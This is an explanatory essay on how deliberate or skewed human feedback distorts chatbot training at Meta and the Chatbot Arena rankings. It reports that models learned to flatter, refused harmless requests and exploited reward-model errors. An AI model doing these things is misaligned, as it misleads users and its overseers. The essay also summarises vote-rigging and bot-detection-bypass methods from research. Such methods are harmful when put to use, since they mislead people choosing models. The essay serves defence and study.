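Meta has published a more detailed record of training on feedback over many rounds. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed them between January 2024 and April 2025 and released the last eight after the public launch.

The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared answers. Meta also built models to predict how users would react to an answer: whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes, respond with a heart, a thumb up or a thumb down, or write a comment about it. The team found four problems with these predictions:

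| What happened in the chats | What a model rewarded for the predicted reaction would learn |
|---|---|
| Users ignored helpful clarifying questions and gave a thumbs up to the final answer | To give long answers instead of asking questions |
| Users often gave a thumbs up at the end of a chat, where thanks and good wishes are common | To flatter |
| The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation | Little about quality, because the predictor could score the activity instead of the answer |
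| Earlier messages showed whether the user was already satisfied | Little about the latest answer, because the predictor relied on the user's earlier mood |

All four problems can arise when every user rates sincerely, so a company has good reason to limit the influence of user ratings even if it has never seen a strategic one.

A reward model trained on user conversations rated the twelfth version's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In a live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and afterwards aimed to keep such win rates below 65%.

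Because of this failure and the four problems, Meta used the predicted reactions only to help choose training examples, not to steer reinforcement learning directly. It used just two of them, continued conversation and thumbs up. Meta's models write several answers to a user's prompt, and the best one becomes a training example if its score is high enough.

This means a user's click passes through several steps before it affects the model. Suppose the annotators' reward model scores three candidate answers 2.0, 1.9 and 1.0, and the predicted thumbs up can add at most 0.2. False ratings could then raise the second answer above the first, but could not raise the third above either. If reinforcement learning used predicted thumbs up directly as the reward, training would keep pushing the model toward answers with higher predictions, including answers that no annotator would approve of.

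Meta also removes near-identical prompts from the conversations it selects for training and limits any one character to 3% of those conversations. A group that sent the same request thousands of times would therefore add little to this part of the data.

Users can't see these layers, so someone who gives a false thumbs up can't tell whether Meta discarded it, outweighed it or used it to choose an example. The layers reduce the influence of honest ratings just as much, and they leave annotators with more influence than users.

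A strategic annotator would face different obstacles. In one experiment, three annotators judged each comparison. Reward models trained only on unanimous judgements correctly predicted 70.9% of unanimous judgements in a separate test set, and those trained on all judgements, including contradictory ones, predicted 70.6%. Requiring unanimity therefore barely improved accuracy, but it would change the effect of lying. If an annotator lies about 30 comparisons on which the other two agree, and the company picks one of the three labels at random each time, about ten false labels get through. Under unanimity none do, but the company loses all 30 comparisons, so one annotator could quietly remove a topic from the data.

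### How long old feedback lasts

Meta's record also gives some indication of how long labels affect later models. Each new reward model was trained on all the preference data collected so far. The September 2024 model correctly predicted 72.5% of the judgements in that month's main batch, but only 57.2% of those in October's. The December model, which was also trained on three later batches, correctly predicted 74.2% of September's judgements. Training on later labels had added new preferences without erasing the old ones. A pattern that came from false labels in September would probably have survived too, unless later labels contradicted it.

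A habit can persist without support from the reward model. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the answers before scoring them, so the reward model couldn't favour them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model imitated the earlier messages in each conversation. Those messages can include answers from previous versions of the model. So if false feedback gives one version a bad habit, later versions may learn it from old conversations, even after the company has deleted the feedback.

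On the other hand, Meta corrected several problems within a few versions. Emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12, and the team reduced it by changing the annotators' guidelines and the mix of data. Refusals of harmless requests also peaked early and then fell. But Meta was tracking these faults, and a company can use repeated updates to undo damage only if it measures that damage.

### Public rankings with a published rule

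Public rankings of AI models resemble elections much more closely. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one before the site reveals the models' names. Arena states publicly that it turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, and in its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promises to publish all the votes behind the ranking from July 2025. Unlike a chatbot user, someone who wants to promote a model therefore knows both the rule and most of the votes.

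Companies also have a clear motive to cheat, because a high rank is good publicity, and so do outsiders, who can bet on the result. Struct lists a market, with about $220,000 in trades, on whether a company's model will reach first place on the ranking by the end of June 2026.

An attacker first has to find out which models wrote the two anonymous answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) showed that simple word counts can identify a chosen model with over 95% accuracy. The paper's simulated attacker votes for that model whenever it appears and otherwise abstains. Most comparisons therefore produce no vote, because any one model appears in only 1–2% of them.

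In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found a more efficient method. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each vote changes the scores of the two models being compared and, through them, the scores of others. An attacker can therefore help model A by voting against its closest rival, even when A isn't in the comparison. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) connect this to the Borda count, where voters can help their favourite by ranking its main rival last. They also tested a simple strategy of voting for A if it appears and otherwise voting for the worse of the two models.

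Finally, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, calculated which few votes matter most. All the figures below come from simulations with real past votes, and none of the researchers changed the live ranking.

| Simulation | Votes in the data | Effect on the chosen model | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1.7 million | From 5th place to 1st | 3,127, out of 206,000 comparisons viewed |
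| Huang and colleagues | 1.7 million | From 129th place to 125th | 381, out of 24,000 comparisons viewed |
| Min and colleagues | 1.7 million | Up about 10 places on average | 20,000 |
| Fleisig and colleagues | 100,000 | Up 2–3 places | Under 2,000 |
| Oyarhoseini and colleagues | 57,477 | From 2nd place to 1st | 9 new votes, or 3 reversed ones |

The result in the last row requires an attacker who can choose which models to compare or reverse other people's votes, and Arena's users can do neither. So few votes are enough only because the top two models were almost level. Thirty random changes barely affected the overall order. Across several datasets, it took on average 13 times as many changes to reverse two neighbouring models so clearly that their margins of error no longer overlapped.

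The other figures describe attacks that are closer to what a real user could do. The 3,127 votes were only 0.2% of all votes in the data, or about 7% of those the promoted model had already received. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of false votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of honest ones, so larger rankings are safer, but only in proportion to their size. By that estimate, the shift of 2–3 places that took up to 2,000 votes would take up to 100,000 on Arena's text ranking, which has more than 5 million votes.

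### What knowing the rule is worth

Min and colleagues also tested how much an attacker gains from knowing more. In a smaller simulation with 25 models, an attacker who voted only when the chosen model appeared raised it by a little under two places on average. An attacker who also used the published scores to vote on other models raised it by about three places, and one who had the full vote history raised it by about five.

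Not knowing how others are voting gave much less protection. When other users cast up to 100,000 votes that the attacker couldn't see, the chosen model lost only about one place on average. As with averaged ratings, each false vote has an effect whatever others do. Uncertainty about which models wrote the answers gave more protection. When the attacker couldn't identify the models in half of the comparisons, the gain from the two more efficient methods fell from about ten places to between four and six.

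Publishing the ranking also makes attackers harder to catch. Arena can look for users whose votes differ from those of ordinary users, and Huang and colleagues found that this exposes attackers who vote at random whenever their chosen model is absent. But attackers can easily avoid detection by using the published ranking to vote like everyone else in those comparisons. If Arena publishes slightly wrong scores, it can detect attackers who copy them, but the ranking becomes less useful to everyone else.

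Making each vote more expensive avoids this trade-off. Huang and colleagues estimate that an attack on a site without defences would cost about $440, mostly for learning to recognize the model. If the site accepts each prompt only once, the attacker has to prepare a new one for every vote, at about $2.20 each. The 206,000 comparisons for the move from fifth to first place would then cost about $450,000, which is more than the total amount traded in the betting market, though a large AI company could afford it.

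Users can attack a ranking with honest votes by asking only questions that suit their favourite model. When Fleisig and colleagues simulated this, one model rose from 33rd to 18th place when the added votes all came from prompts in Hungarian. No test for dishonest votes would catch this, because every vote is sincere. Giving each group of similar prompts a fixed weight, however many votes it attracts, would help. The same attack could work on a company that trains on whatever its users choose to rate.

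A rigged ranking does less lasting harm than a badly trained model. It can mislead people who are choosing a model, but it doesn't change any model's answers. If Arena finds false votes, it can delete them and recalculate the scores, whereas a company that finds false ratings in its training data has to retrain the model or go back to an older version. The difference shrinks when others reuse the ranking's data. Fleisig and colleagues warn that if developers test new models on prompts from a rigged ranking, those tests will favour models similar to the one the attacker promoted.

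### The missing estimate

None of these sources estimates how common strategic misreporting is. OpenAI and Meta describe user feedback as biased or noisy, but they don't say how much of the bias or noise is deliberate. The ranking studies show what a given number of false votes would do, not how many people cast them.

In January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it was not aware of any attempts to manipulate its ranking. This is weak evidence that there were none, because an attacker who imitates ordinary voters is hard to detect. In one simulation by Min and colleagues, an attacker who cast about 20% of votes normally was caught only 20% of the time and kept more than 85% of the gain. The site's defences against automated voting also had gaps. In October 2024, Zhao, Rush and Goyal sent 100 automated queries to the live site and got past its bot detection (*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation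 of Chatbots*, 2024).

Arena and Meta could start with data they already have. Arena discards votes when an answer reveals a model's name. It could count how many users ask for the name before they vote, and check whether those users then favour one company's models more than other users do. Meta could check whether some annotators disagree with their colleagues on one topic but agree with them on everything else. Like the filters for unreliable users, both methods would flag some people wrongly and miss others, so each company would have to ask some of the people it flags why they voted as they did.
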